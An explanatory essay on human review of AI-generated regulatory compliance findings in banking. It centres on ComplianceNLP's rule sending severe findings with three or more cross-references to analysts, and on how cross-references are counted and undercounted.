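# Mandatory human review of AI compliance findings, and cross-reference counts as its trigger

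## AI compliance findings and why people are asked to check them

Regulatory compliance is the work of keeping a firm's conduct and internal policies in line with the law. For banks, the law keeps changing. Thomson Reuters counted more than 60,000 regulatory events across 190 countries in 2022. *ComplianceNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes this volume as far beyond what human compliance teams can follow. Someone has to read the relevant updates, compare them with the firm's policies and identify where the policies fall short. Firms have begun to give parts of this work to AI systems, which produce compliance findings. A compliance finding is an AI system's statement that an internal policy does or does not meet a legal obligation, usually with a severity grade.

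AI compliance findings can be wrong, and the firm answers to the regulator when they are. The law also requires human oversight for some uses of AI. The common safeguard is mandatory review, in which a person must finish checking a finding before it takes effect. But checking every finding takes up much of the time the AI was supposed to save, so the firm has to choose which ones to review. One way to choose is by the complexity of the source text, measured by the number of other provisions it cites. ComplianceNLP, a system on trial at one financial institution, uses a rule of this kind for its severe findings. Whether such a rule selects the right findings depends on where in the process errors occur.

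### One rule change, from legal text to action

Guo and colleagues trace an update concerning Article 25(2) of MiFID II, the European Union's main law on investment services. The article requires investment firms to assess whether a product or service suits the client.

The system first extracts obligations from the legal text. Each obligation is a single duty that specifies who must do what, and under which conditions. Under Article 25(2), an investment firm must obtain information about a client's knowledge, experience, financial situation and investment objectives when it gives investment advice or manages a portfolio. The word "shall" marks this as a duty rather than a permission or a recommendation. The system also records that Article 25(2) refers to Articles 54 to 56 of a more detailed EU regulation on how to carry out the assessment, and to Article 25(3) on services that involve no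 advice.

In the matching step, software converts the obligation and each clause of the bank's policies into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then scores how close they are, adjusting for differences in naming ("credit institution" in the law, "bank" in the policy). The best match, a section on taking on new clients, scored 0.52. A score below 0.6 counted as a possible gap, meaning an obligation that the bank's policies fail to meet, in part or in full. A language model then classified this one as a partial gap. The policy required staff to collect information on the client's financial situation and objectives at the start of the relationship, but it did not require them to reassess knowledge and experience each time they gave advice, and it omitted the procedures in Articles 54 to 56.

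That cut-off of 0.6 is a decision about what people will ever get to see. For live use the team set it at 0.45, and under the rule as they write it, a clause that scores 0.52 would then pass with no gap report at all. (They describe 0.45 as the setting that finds more gaps, which is hard to square with the rule.)

The report graded the gap Major on the severity scale used by Guo and colleagues, which runs from Minor through Moderate and Major to Critical. Severity measures the harm to expect if the gap is real and stays open. The report also recommended changes to the policy. The machine's output began to affect the bank only after an analyst confirmed the finding and sent it to the committee that reviews policies.

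Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, built a prototype at Erste Bank in Austria that takes the bank's internal policy as given and checks corporate loan applications against it. A model first turns a 50-page lending policy into separate rules, which experts can inspect and correct. The prototype then compares each application with each rule and gives a verdict with reasons. Roman, Rafferty and Devereux (2026), in *CTRAG*, built a system for vendor audits. It uses a company's own documents to answer questions drawn from regulatory guidelines, such as whether staff have assigned roles when a security incident happens. They deployed a proof of concept inside a Big Four professional services firm.

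*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a survey from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), found that 63% of firms already running AI at scale used it for regulatory compliance, compared with 34% of firms still exploring or piloting AI. Those figures include pilots, and outside software development and fraud detection, most of the uses in the survey were still at the pilot or development stage.

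### What the language model does and what it gets to read

A large language model is a statistical model trained on vast amounts of text to predict and produce more text. Given a legal duty and a policy clause, it can write a judgement on whether the clause satisfies the duty, with reasons. Older software mostly sorted sentences into categories with little explanation, and it struggled with partial compliance. *Rethinking Legal Compliance Automation* (Hassani, Sabetzadeh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rule that a data breach notice must contain the nature of the breach, the data protection officer's contact details, the consequences and the measures taken. A contract clause that mentions only the nature of the breach meets only one part of the rule. A language model can explain which parts are missing, which a yes-or-no label cannot show.

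The model's training does not supply the bank's internal policies, and its recall of a statute may be out of date or wrong. Most compliance systems therefore add retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model to answer from. Roman and colleagues split their documents into chunks, and in their preferred setting the model received four chunks of about 800 characters for each question. Chunk size is a compromise, because a short chunk can separate a duty from its conditions and a long one can bury the relevant line in unrelated text. Whatever the size, the model works only from the passages that the search returns.

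Legal texts make this harder because their provisions depend on one another. A cross-reference is a place where one provision points to another that must be read with it. Hassani and colleagues quote a short example from section 45(1) of a health-privacy text, which lets a custodian of health information disclose it to an outside body, "contingent upon the entity meeting the requirements outlined in subsection (3)". A system that retrieves section 45(1) without subsection (3) finds the permission but misses the requirements that determine whether a given disclosure is allowed.

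Something like this nearly happened in the MiFID II case. An ordinary text search ranked the passages from Articles 54 to 56 fourth and fifth out of five, behind loosely related provisions of the older MiFID I. ComplianceNLP also has a map of which provisions cite which, and used it to move the right passages up because they are one citation away from Article 25(2). In Voboril's prototype, the lending policy refers to 38 related documents and references that the project left out of scope. Most of the "missing information" verdicts came from rules that pointed to documents the checker could not open. An analyst can at least see that those findings are incomplete, but if a model fills the gap with a plausible guess, the finding looks like any other.

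### False alarms, omissions and grounding

A gap report can go wrong in two directions. A false alarm is a reported gap that does not exist. An omission is a real gap that the AI did not report. Suppose that a system compares 200 obligations with a firm's policies, and that someone later establishes the truth about every one of them (the numbers are invented):

| | Real gap | No real gap | Total |
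|---|---|---|---|
| AI reported a gap | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| AI reported no gap | 10 | 142 | 152 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Precision is the share of reported gaps that are real, here 40 out of 48, or 83%. Recall is the share of real gaps that the system reported, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. An analyst who checks all 48 reported gaps without error can raise the precision of the department's final findings to 100%. Recall stays at 80% because the ten missed gaps are among the 152 obligations that the system did not flag.

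Precision is fairly easy to measure in practice, since analysts confirm or reject the gaps they see. Recall is harder because nobody has the full list of real gaps. In their trial, Guo and colleagues estimated it by running the AI alongside the old manual process (a parallel run). They divided the number of gaps the AI caught by that number plus the number it missed but the manual process found. This leaves out gaps that both missed, which makes the estimate too high. If the manual process in the invented example had found only six of the ten omissions, the estimate would be 40 out of 46, or 87%.

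Designers can reduce omissions by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. Roman and colleagues found that their models often answered "no evidence" where the human analysts had recorded a failure, so in the final version they counted every such answer as non-compliant. This reduced omissions but also flagged companies whose evidence of compliance the search had failed to find. Voboril's checker also tends to flag too much, which she considers better than overlooking violations. Most compliance staff would probably agree. A false alarm wastes an afternoon or, at worst, leads to a needless change in policy, while an omission can leave a firm in breach until a supervisor finds it. But a long run of false alarms can make reviewers less likely to notice a finding that matters.

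Grounding accuracy measures the share of AI statements that the cited source text supports. For example, the statement that Article 25(2) requires firms to ask about a client's investment objectives is grounded if the article does require it. ComplianceNLP tests this by running a second, smaller model over each sentence of a gap report. The check helps catch invented legal requirements, but a finding can pass it and still be wrong.

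Roman and colleagues describe some vendors that met a security requirement through their cloud provider, which did the necessary work for them. The human analysts counted these vendors as compliant. The system often had the relevant passages but still judged the vendors non-compliant because they did not meet the requirement themselves. Every sentence in such a report could be true to its source, but the mistake lies in the step from the evidence to the verdict. The model needed worked examples in its instructions before its verdicts came closer to the analysts'.

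A gap report also makes claims about two texts, the law and the policy. In the MiFID II case, the grounding check confirmed all three sentences against the legal provisions. But a directive cannot confirm that a bank's own policy lacks a clause on reassessment. Someone has to read the policy for that, including the sections that the matching step did not select. When Guo and colleagues removed the grounding check in testing, grounding accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points, while the score for classifying gaps fell by half a point. The check had been filtering out bad explanations but hardly changed the verdicts. Evidence that some feature of a text lowers grounding accuracy is therefore a reason to suspect that it also produces wrong findings, but that has to be tested separately.

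### What a review policy has to settle

A firm that wants people to check only some findings must decide what triggers a review, what the reviewer does, and what happens to the findings that aren't reviewed.

The trigger is the condition under which a person must review a finding. It can be based on severity, a feature of the source text such as its cross-references, or a signal from the model. In Voboril's prototype, for example, the model can return the verdict "manual review required" when it cannot assess a rule, as it did for a rule with unclear requirements on capital and cash flow. This works only for difficulties that the model flags, because when the model is confidently wrong, it returns an ordinary verdict.

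Review can mean anything from a quick approval to an hour spent reading the statute. Guo and colleagues describe a case about the liquid assets a bank must hold, in which a sentence in the AI's explanation scored poorly on grounding because it relied on a chain of references from international banking standards into EU law. The analyst checked that link by hand before confirming the compliance gap. A reviewer who had read only the AI's summary would have had nothing to compare it with. People who work with automated advice also tend to accept it without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias.

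Findings that don't trigger mandatory review are usually the majority, but most discussions give them too little attention. They may take effect unread, wait in a queue, or go into a pool from which someone draws a random sample. During the trial of ComplianceNLP, analysts reviewed all outputs, so no finding depended on the trigger to reach a reader. In later phases, the bank plans to let low-severity findings through with less review, and Guo and colleagues intend to audit a random 5% of them.

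These choices balance analyst time against escaped errors, which are mistakes that go uncorrected and take effect. In the invented table, if each review takes fifteen minutes, reading all 48 gap reports takes twelve hours. A trigger that selects 20 of them cuts this to five hours. If those 20 contain five of the eight false alarms and reviewers catch four of the five, one false alarm escapes because reviewers miss it and three escape because nobody reviews them. The ten omissions also escape, as they would if reviewers read all 48 reports. A better trigger would select more of the false alarms, and a better review would catch more of those selected. The firm can catch omissions only if it also has people check some of the obligations for which the AI reported no gap.

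A cautious firm can read every finding when there are only a few dozen, but this gets harder as the number grows. In *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (February 2026), Jakubowski reported that industry participants had told the Bank of England that their established controls were under strain as AI moved into core processes.

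## A bank's rule for severe findings with three or more cross-references

ComplianceNLP covers the rules of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), MiFID II, and Basel III, the international standards on the capital and liquid assets that banks must hold. Together they account for about 48% of a year's regulatory updates. Guo and colleagues built the system, tested it on labelled examples, then ran it for four months inside a financial institution. Their review rule applies only after a series of automatic steps, and each step affects which findings the rule can select.

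### How the system arrives at a finding

Before any update arrives, the software builds a graph of the law. The graph contains 12,847 provisions (4,932 from SEC rules, 4,218 from MiFID II and 3,697 from Basel III), along with the duties they impose, the kinds of firm they bind, numerical limits and past enforcement actions. Some of its 34,219 links record that one provision amends, replaces or cites another. The graph updates overnight, so a new provision can be missing for up to 18 hours.

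When an update comes in, a small language model trained on legal text does three jobs on each sentence. It marks terms of 23 kinds, such as the regulated firm, the effective date or a threshold value. It sorts the sentence into obligation, permission, prohibition or recommendation. Then it links each cross-reference to its target in the graph, which presumably gives the review rule its count. Mistakes here carry forward. On 150 test documents, extraction errors spread to later steps in 12.3% of cases and lowered the system's F1 score for finding gaps from 87.7 to 83.4. (F1 combines precision and recall in one number, and 100 is perfect.)

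Next the system collects passages of law that bear on the obligation. It gives each passage a text score, 70% of which reflects similarity of meaning and 30% shared words. It takes the five best passages and reorders them with a second formula:

new score = 0.3 × closeness in the graph + 0.7 × text score

Suppose one passage has a text score of 0.80 but a closeness to the obligation in the graph of only 0.2, while another has a text score of 0.70 and a closeness of 1.0 (invented numbers). Their new scores are 0.62 and 0.79, so the second passage now ranks higher. When Guo and colleagues removed this step, F1 fell by 4.6 points, the largest drop from any component they removed.

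The system then matches the obligation to the policies and classifies any possible gap, as it did in the MiFID II case. At this point the language model can still classify the policy as compliant. It is an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from 2024, which the team trained to imitate the 70-billion-parameter version.

The gap threshold is the least clear part of the design. At 0.6, the evaluation setting, the system found 79.8% of the full gaps in the test set (recall), and 83.2% of its full-gap verdicts were right (precision). At 0.45, the live setting, recall rose to 91.2% and precision fell to 72.8%. A system that flags more obligations would produce that pattern, but under the published procedure the lower threshold should flag fewer. Perhaps the team described the comparison the wrong way round, or applied the live threshold to some other score. Given the number of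 pairs of each kind in the test set, the figures for 0.45 also imply about 480 verdicts on only 423 pairs. An outsider therefore can't tell which obligations lead to a gap report, and the review rule applies only to those that do.

In the last step, a model called MiniCheck checks grounding. The system flags outputs that score below a cut-off (0.85 by default) for a person to read. Two compliance experts judged 200 outputs by hand, and MiniCheck's results matched their judgements on 91.8%. Most disagreements concerned neighbouring provisions, such as Article 25(1) and Article 25(2) of MiFID II.

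### Four months beside the manual process

The parallel run lasted from October 2025 to January 2026 at an institution that Guo and colleagues do not name. Twelve analysts from three regulatory teams took part. The system processed 9,847 updates and flagged 1,243 potential gaps, about one for every eight updates. Analysts confirmed 1,127 of them, a precision of 90.7%, and the other 116 were false alarms.

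The manual process found 47 gaps that the system had missed, and from these the team estimated a recall of 96.0%. The system flagged 31 potential gaps that the manual process had not, and analysts confirmed 24 of them. The system therefore missed about twice as many gaps as the manual process did. The difference may be larger, because Guo and colleagues describe the 24 as gaps that the manual process had not *yet* flagged, so it might have found some of them later.

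Of the 47 missed gaps, 3 were Critical, 11 Major, 19 Moderate and 14 Minor. Nearly half (23) came from chains of Basel III amendments, where one document revises another. Another 14 came from MiFID II duties that the text implies but doesn't state. A cross-reference rule is meant to guard against errors in material like the Basel III chains, but in these cases the system had reported no gap for an analyst to confirm or reject.

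Over the four months, precision rose from 88.2% to 92.4%, and the override rate, the share of AI outputs that analysts changed or rejected, fell from 11.4% to 6.1%. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that easier updates or changes in the analysts' habits may explain part of this improvement. The team also retrained the model during the trial, after a Basel III amendment arrived with conditions nested across several articles, a structure that was rare in the training data. The system's average confidence on the affected documents dropped to 0.62, compared with 0.84 overall. A monitoring dashboard detected the drop within six hours, and the team had retrained the model within 48.

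People also had to sort a manual queue of findings that the software could not reliably categorize. These made up 5.9% of outputs, and the institution's compliance platform required them to fit a 15-year-old scheme with 847 categories. A firm that counts "findings reviewed by a person" should leave these cases out, since choosing a category for a finding does not test whether the finding is right.

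### The rule and its other wordings

Under the rule described by Guo and colleagues, analysts must review any High or Critical finding whose source obligation has at least three cross-references. They justify it by the drop in grounding accuracy as cross-references increase, from 97.1% for obligations with none to 84.6% for those with three or more. The rule doesn't cover a Critical finding with two cross-references or a Moderate one with six.

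The paper describes the policy differently elsewhere. In its discussion of the grounding check's weaknesses, mandatory review covers *all* High and Critical findings, however many references the source contains. Its ethics statement likewise requires human review of all high-severity findings. In the worked example on bank liquidity, the review follows from a policy for obligations with three or more references, with no mention of severity. In the comparison of the three bodies of regulation, every Basel III document gets mandatory review because the system performs worst on Basel III. Low grounding scores also trigger a flag for human review.

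The published rule also refers to High findings, but the system's severity scale has no High grade. "High" probably means Major, since the plan for full deployment keeps human review for Critical and Major findings. But software that applied the rule literally would send only Critical findings to an analyst.

The paper's three worked examples help show how far the wordings differ. One is the MiFID II finding on client suitability, a Major gap with two listed references. Another concerns an SEC rule on how companies disclose the link between executive pay and financial performance. The system found the institution's policy compliant, with two references, and an analyst agreed. The third is the Basel III liquidity finding, a Critical gap with three references.

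| Findings sent to review | Client suitability | Executive pay | Bank liquidity | Rough number among the 1,243 flagged gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High and Critical, with three or more references | No | No | Yes | 40 |
| All High and Critical | Yes, if High means Major | No | Yes | 370 |
| All with three or more references | No | No | Yes | 140 |
| All from Basel III documents | No | No | Yes | 300 |
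| Low grounding score | No | No | Yes | Not known |

The numbers in the last column are estimates, because Guo and colleagues don't break down the flagged gaps by severity or reference count. In their extraction test set, 11% of sentences had three or more references. In their gap test set, 102 of 423 pairs came from Basel III. The trial's only severity counts are for the missed gaps, and 14 of those 47 were Critical or Major. The estimates apply these shares to the 1,243 flagged gaps and assume that severe findings are no more likely than others to have many references. If every finding with three or more references were also severe, the first number would rise to about 140.

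Even so, an analyst could handle 40 alongside other work, while 370 would take up a good part of a team's time. A bank might well run several triggers at once. For example, it could coherently review all Basel III documents and all severe findings from the other two frameworks. But the rule with both conditions would then add no reviews, since every finding it selects is severe and already goes to review. It would also add none if the bank reviewed all findings with three or more references. The reference count makes a difference for severe findings only if the bank is prepared to let some of them through without mandatory review.

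The executive pay example points to a weakness in both severity-based versions. A finding that a policy is compliant has no severity grade, so neither version can select it for human review, even if the system has wrongly concluded that the policy satisfies a long and heavily cross-referenced obligation. A rule based on references alone would select that finding, as long as it applied to findings of compliance as well as to gaps.

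How the bank counts references can also change whether a finding goes to mandatory review. The client suitability finding has two references on the system's list, but one of them covers Articles 54 to 56 of the more detailed regulation. If the bank counted each article separately, the total would be four, and the finding would go to mandatory review under the rule with both conditions, provided that High means Major.

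### No wording has been tested as a filter

Analysts reviewed every output during the trial, so the precision of 90.7% applies to all the gaps the system flagged, before any rule selected among them. It does not show how many errors analysts would have missed if they had read only the findings the rule selects. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not verified how the system performs with less human review. About a third of the analysts also accepted outputs at first without checking them independently.

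The team could answer much of this question from the trial's records, without running another trial. It logged disagreements between analysts and the system, so it could sort the 116 false alarms by severity and number of references and count how many each wording of the rule would have selected. If the narrowest wording selected 40 flagged gaps, and false alarms were no more common among them than elsewhere, those 40 would include about four false alarms. The rule would have to select clearly more than four to be justified as a way of finding errors. Guo and colleagues have not published that comparison.

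Another defence of the rule is that errors in severe findings do more harm, so a bank should check these findings even if errors are no more common in them. That is some reason to review all severe findings, but it doesn't justify exempting those with fewer than three cross-references. The exemption needs evidence that those findings are safer, and the trial's only evidence for this is the decline in grounding accuracy, which need not mean more wrong verdicts.

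### The Basel III liquidity finding

The most detailed example of a mandatory review involves the liquidity coverage ratio, a Basel III rule that requires a bank to hold enough high-quality liquid assets to survive 30 days of financial stress. An amendment changes which assets qualify. The system extracts a duty for internationally active banks: when they calculate the ratio, they may count central bank reserves (money held at the central bank) in the top class of assets only if the reserves meet certain operational requirements and the supervisor approves their use under stress.

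The source is paragraph 50 of a document that Guo and colleagues identify as d424. The system finds three references in it: paragraphs 28 to 31 of an earlier document, d295, on operational requirements; Article 412(1) of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, which applies the liquidity rule in Europe; and paragraph 52 of d424 itself, on the supervisor's discretion. Three references are just enough to meet the threshold. The link to EU law had the lowest confidence score, 0.84, and if the system had missed it, the count would have been two.

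Retrieval was difficult too. A text search alone put the relevant paragraph of d295 seventh, outside the top five, and did not return Article 412(1) at all. The graph moved the first up to second place and added the other by following citations from one document to the next. This goes beyond the procedure described earlier, which only reorders the five passages that the text search has already chosen, so the live system must do something more. (Guo and colleagues count three steps through the graph, but the chain they print has two.)

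The institution's closest policy, on the composition of its liquidity buffer, scored 0.31, below both settings of the gap threshold. The system reported a full gap and graded it Critical. According to the report, the policy still used the criteria in d295 and omitted the updated operational requirements, the need for supervisory approval and the interaction with EU law. MiniCheck verified four of the report's five sentences with 0.87 confidence. The remaining sentence scored 0.71 because it depended on the chain into EU law, and the system flagged it for mandatory review. The analyst checked the EU reference by hand, confirmed the gap and escalated it to the head of treasury within 24 hours.

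This finding would have gone to an analyst under any of the wordings because it is Critical, has three references, comes from Basel III and contains a sentence with a low grounding score. The example therefore can't show what the reference count adds. It also doesn't show a reviewer correcting the AI, since the analyst agreed with the finding.

The document numbers in the example also don't match its paragraph numbers. The paragraph numbers fit well with the liquidity coverage ratio standard, which the Basel Committee, the international body that writes these standards, set out in January 2013. Paragraphs 28 to 31 of that standard contain the operational requirements, and paragraph 50 limits the central bank reserves that a bank may count to those it can draw on under stress. But d424 is the Committee's *Basel III* (2017), a package of reforms to how banks measure risk, with a capital floor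 and a leverage ratio, and d295 is its *Basel III* (2014), which sets the net stable funding ratio, a separate rule about keeping a bank's sources of funding stable.

The operational requirements and the condition on central bank reserves are in the same 2013 standard, although the example treats the second as a later replacement for the first. If the system issued the finding in this form, its claim that d424 had replaced the liquidity criteria in d295 was wrong, and the analyst could have discovered this by opening either document. Guo and colleagues may instead have confused the document numbers when they wrote up the case, or put the example together to illustrate the process. In any of these cases, the example explains how the review is supposed to work but is poor evidence that it worked.

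### Limits of the trial

All the operational results come from one institution. Guo and colleagues also tested gap detection on 87 obligation–policy pairs from a European bank. The system's F1 score was 84.1 without adaptation and 86.3 after they adjusted its matching step with 50 local examples. This is some evidence that the system can work elsewhere, but the test did not involve the review rule.

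In the small user study, twelve analysts handled 96 updates, eight each, both manually and with the system's help. They knew when they were using the system, which may have made them faster or more careful than usual. Their conclusions with the system matched the manual ones in 89 of the 96 cases. Guo and colleagues do not report which conclusion was right in the other seven, and those cases would be the most useful for judging whether the AI misleads reviewers or corrects them.

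Outsiders cannot rerun the main test of gap detection, because the institution's data agreements prevent the team from releasing it in its current form. The three people who evaluated the system also built it, and all have ties to Stellaris AI, a company that supported the work. When the University of Hong Kong announced the company's language model, it described Stellaris AI as a spin-off from its computer science department, named Wu as chief executive and credited Yiu and Wu with the idea for the model (HKU, 2023). Guo has been the company's chief operating officer since 2023, according to her CV, though the paper lists only her university affiliation. Such ties are common in applied research and do not make the figures wrong, but no independent group has yet repeated the trial.

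## How cross-references are counted

A rule that applies to obligations with three or more cross-references requires software to count the references in every obligation, and different conventions give different counts for the same text. Section 4101(a) of Title 12 of the United States Code, the official collection of federal statutes, is an example. Its first sentence lets owners of certain low-income housing prepay a mortgage only with a plan approved "under this subchapter" or in accordance with section 4114. Its second sentence sets the same two conditions for ending a mortgage insurance contract under section 1715t. Depending on the convention, an obligation in this passage has between one and five references.

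### From a citation to a link

In *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law*, Katz, Coupette and colleagues (2020) processed 25 years of federal statutes from the United States and Germany in three steps. The first was to search the text for strings that look like citations. A simple search pattern was enough for American statutes, which cite in a fairly uniform way. German references are easy to spot because they start with "§" or "Art.", but they may continue with sentence and item numbers and end with the name of another law, so the team also needed a list of all the laws in force at the time.

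The second step turns each string into one or more keys. For an American statute, a key consists of a title and a section number, so "section 4114 of this title" becomes Title 12, section 4114. In the third step, the software looks for that key among the sections in the same year's version of the law and stores a link if the section exists. The result is a graph, with points for sections and arrows for the references between them.

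This graph includes repeated references, so section 4101(a) contributes three arrows, two to section 4114 and one to section 1715t. Without repeats, it would have two references and fall below a threshold of three. *Measuring Law Over Time* (Coupette, Beckedorf and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to regulations and reported counts both with and without repeats.

Both projects link whole sections, which suits a map of national law but is too coarse for a duty that depends on one sentence of a long section. In *Bundesrecht*, Darji, Heckelmann and colleagues (2026) released free software that resolves German references to subsections, sentences, numbered items and letters. It first rewrites each citation as a list of complete references, filling in the section and the name of the law wherever the drafter left them out. "§§ 12–15 BGB", which cites the German Civil Code, becomes four references,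 and "§ 2 Abs. 1 Nr. 1, Nr. 7, Abs. 2 UrhG", which cites the copyright act, becomes three. The abbreviation "f." adds the next section. The abbreviation "ff." means "and the following sections" but does not specify a number, so the software leaves it unexpanded unless the user supplies one.

The software then looks up each reference in a structured copy of 6,873 federal laws and regulations. If it can't find the exact target, it returns the nearest level above it and adds a note. A request for sentence 99 of a subsection, for example, returns the whole subsection.

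On 2,944 hand-labelled references, the software's F1 score was 99.6 for the section or article number and 97.3 for the sentence number. It was 80.0 for letters, but the test contained only 29 of them. The software was given strings already identified as references, so these scores don't cover the first step, finding references in running text. Darji and colleagues did not test the final lookup either, because the labelled data lacked the exact target texts.

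Rewriting references in a standard form matters for any count that leaves out repeats. In the team's data, references to one sentence of Germany's code for the administrative courts were spelled 16 different ways. Software that compares the raw strings would count these as 16 separate targets.

ComplianceNLP finds cross-references using search patterns and a trained classifier. The classifier compares numerical representations of the citing passage and a candidate provision, and estimates whether the passage refers to that provision. It was right on 91.8% of 500 test pairs. Such systems also need maintenance. During the four-month trial, Guo and colleagues had to update their parser because the SEC introduced a new citation format.

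### Conventions that change the count

The three worked examples from ComplianceNLP show how much the count depends on the convention. The system evidently counts citations, because in the client suitability case "Art. 54-56" is one reference and Article 25(3) is the other.

| What the bank counts | Client suitability | Executive pay | Bank liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, as the system lists them | 2 | 2 | 3 |
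| Target provisions, with ranges expanded | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Target provisions outside the source's own article or item | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Citations of other documents | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With a threshold of three, the client suitability obligation meets the threshold under two of the four conventions, and the liquidity obligation meets it under all but the last. Expanding the ranges better reflects how much law an analyst has to consult, but a single citation of "Articles 10 to 40" then puts an obligation far over the threshold, even if the citation only defines the rule's scope. Either convention is defensible, but a bank that doesn't record which one it uses can't say which findings its rule covers.

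A bank must also decide whether to count links in both directions. MiFID II is a directive from 2014, and the regulation that contains Articles 54 to 56 dates from 2017. Article 25(2) can't cite those articles unless a later amendment added the citation. More likely, the regulation cites the directive and the system followed the link backwards. Regulations usually cite statutes rather than the reverse. Coupette and colleagues found only 90 references from statutes to regulations in all of American federal law in 2019. Counting only a statute's own citations will therefore usually leave out the implementing rules, which often contain the detail that a compliance team needs. For Article 25(2), such a count would find at most one reference.

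Some references don't name a particular section. "Under this subchapter", which appears twice in section 4101(a), refers to a whole group of sections. Coupette and colleagues leave out such references, along with citations of an act by its popular name and terms that rely on a definition elsewhere without citing it. They acknowledge that there are many of these, especially in American regulations, and that including them would change their results. If a bank counted both uses of "under this subchapter", section 4101(a) would have five references.

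Some references point outside the collection. Katz and colleagues filtered out German references to EU legislation because their graph contained only national statutes. ComplianceNLP's graph covers three frameworks but lacks neighbouring laws such as EMIR, the EU's regulation on derivatives, so the system may not resolve references to them. A review rule should still count unresolved references, because the system has not processed the text they point to and an analyst therefore has good reason to read it.

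A plain count also treats all references as equally important. Nair and Anish (2026), in *From Regulation to Requirements*, used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort references into three types. A definition reference imports the meaning of a term, an exception reference limits or conditions when the clause applies, and a neutral reference does neither. The model assigned the right type to 93% of the references it extracted from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and to 95% of those from the EU's AI Act. An analyst who works with the same law every week knows its definitions, but a missed exception can reverse the conclusion about whether a duty applies. A bank could count only exceptions or give them more weight, but the count would then depend on accurate sorting as well as accurate extraction.

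Finally, the count depends on where the software divides the text. Section 4101(a) has three numbered citations when counted as one paragraph. ComplianceNLP analyses text sentence by sentence, and the first sentence has one citation and the second has two, so neither reaches three. Splitting a text into smaller units lowers each unit's count or leaves it unchanged, even though the law is no simpler. Nair and Anish keep lettered sub-points with their parent paragraph because the sub-points make little sense alone, and this raises the count for long paragraphs. A threshold chosen for one way of dividing the text therefore can't simply be reused in a system that divides it differently.

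### How many references the software misses

Guo and colleagues had a compliance expert check 500 randomly chosen links in their graph, and the expert found 94.7% of them correct. Two experts then listed every cross-reference in 150 provisions, and the graph contained 87.3% of them, with a margin of error of 3.8 percentage points. Of the missed references, 68% were implicit, such as a duty to act "consistent with the provisions governing capital requirements", which names no article for a search pattern to match.

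People also find these references difficult. The three compliance experts who labelled the training and test sentences agreed less about cross-references than about anything else. They scored 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, compared with 0.89 for whether a sentence states a duty, a permission, a prohibition or a recommendation. So part of the uncertainty comes from the text, and better software won't remove it.

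The system's F1 score for cross-references also varied by body of law, from 89.7 on SEC rules to 85.3 on MiFID II and 81.2 on Basel III, which has chains of amendments. The count is therefore least reliable for the texts with the most complicated references, which are the ones a rule based on reference counts is supposed to send to human review.

Nair and Anish measured something similar with a different method. Their system gave GPT-5 one clause at a time and asked it to list the explicit references. GPT-5 found 196 of 232 in the GDPR (84.5%) and 306 of 350 in the AI Act (87.4%), with one false extraction across both laws. Most of the references it missed were in unusual grammatical positions. In Article 14(3) of the GDPR, for instance, it missed "paragraphs 1 and 2", which refers to other parts of the same article without naming it.

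These figures are close to the 87.3% for ComplianceNLP, but they measure an easier task because the total excluded implicit references. They also cover only the clauses that an earlier step marked as relevant to software. Another language model, GPT-5.4, seems to have done the scoring, and it may have missed some of the same references. Both studies' systems miss real references more often than they invent false ones, so their counts tend to be too low.

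### What missed references do to a threshold of three

Suppose that the software finds each reference with probability 0.873, and that finding one has no effect on its chance of finding another. An obligation with exactly three references reaches the threshold only if the software finds all three:

0.873 × 0.873 × 0.873 = 0.665

One in three obligations with three references would be counted as having two or fewer, so the rule would not select them. An obligation with four references would still be selected if the software missed one. The chance of finding all four is 0.581, and the chance of finding exactly three is 4 × 0.873³ × 0.127, or 0.338, so the rule would select 92% of these obligations. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of the margin of error.

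| True number of references | If the software finds 83.5% | If it finds 87.3% | If it finds 91.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 67% | 76% |
| 4 | 87% | 92% | 96% |
| 5 | 97% | 98% | 99% |

Missed findings are concentrated at the threshold of three references, where many of the obligations the rule is meant to cover may lie. In ComplianceNLP's extraction test set, 62% of sentences had one reference, 27% had two and 11% had three or more. (These shares add up to 100%, but Guo and colleagues also report grounding accuracy for obligations with no references, so the first group may include those too.) They don't say how many sentences had exactly three. If most of the 11% did, the rule would miss about a third of the findings it is meant to select, or up to 13 of the 40 roughly estimated earlier among the trial's flagged gaps.

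The assumption that misses are independent is probably wrong, because a drafter who leaves out article numbers once is likely to do it again in the same provision. In the extreme case, the software would find either every reference in a provision or none, and 87% of obligations with three references would reach the threshold. However, the software will find a smaller share of the references than average in some obligations with heavily nested references, so fewer of those will reach the threshold. The 67% is therefore a rough guide to the size of the problem. A bank could get a more accurate figure by having analysts count the references in a few hundred obligations and comparing their counts with the software's.

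That comparison should use the same count as the rule. The 87.3% describes links in the graph, but ComplianceNLP also resolves references each time it extracts an obligation from a new document, and it is unclear from the published rule which count applies. A wrong link also matters less for counting than for retrieval. If the software links a citation to Article 25(1) instead of Article 25(2), the language model may be given the wrong text, but the count still goes up by one.

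False links can also push obligations over the threshold. If they are spread evenly, an obligation with two real references has roughly a 7% chance of being counted as having three or more. The result is an unnecessary review, which does less harm than a missed one.

Lowering the threshold to two would largely solve the undercounting. An obligation with three references would then have a 96% chance of selection, because the software could miss one reference and still select it. But the rule would also select obligations that have only two references, and the share of sentences it covers could rise from 11% to as much as 38%.

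### Measures that go beyond direct references

A direct count includes only the references in the provision itself, although a cited provision may cite others. *Law Smells* (Coupette, Hartung and colleagues, 2021) borrows the idea of a "code smell", programmers' term for a surface sign of a deeper problem. One of its legal versions is the large reference tree. To build the tree, the software starts at one provision, follows its references, then follows the references in each provision it reaches, including every provision only once. The size of the tree is the number of references needed to connect these provisions.

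Suppose that provision A cites only B, B cites C and D, and D cites E and F. A has one direct reference but five references in its full tree. Provision G cites three definitions that cite nothing further, so it has three references by either count. A rule based on direct references selects G but not A, though A probably takes longer to understand.

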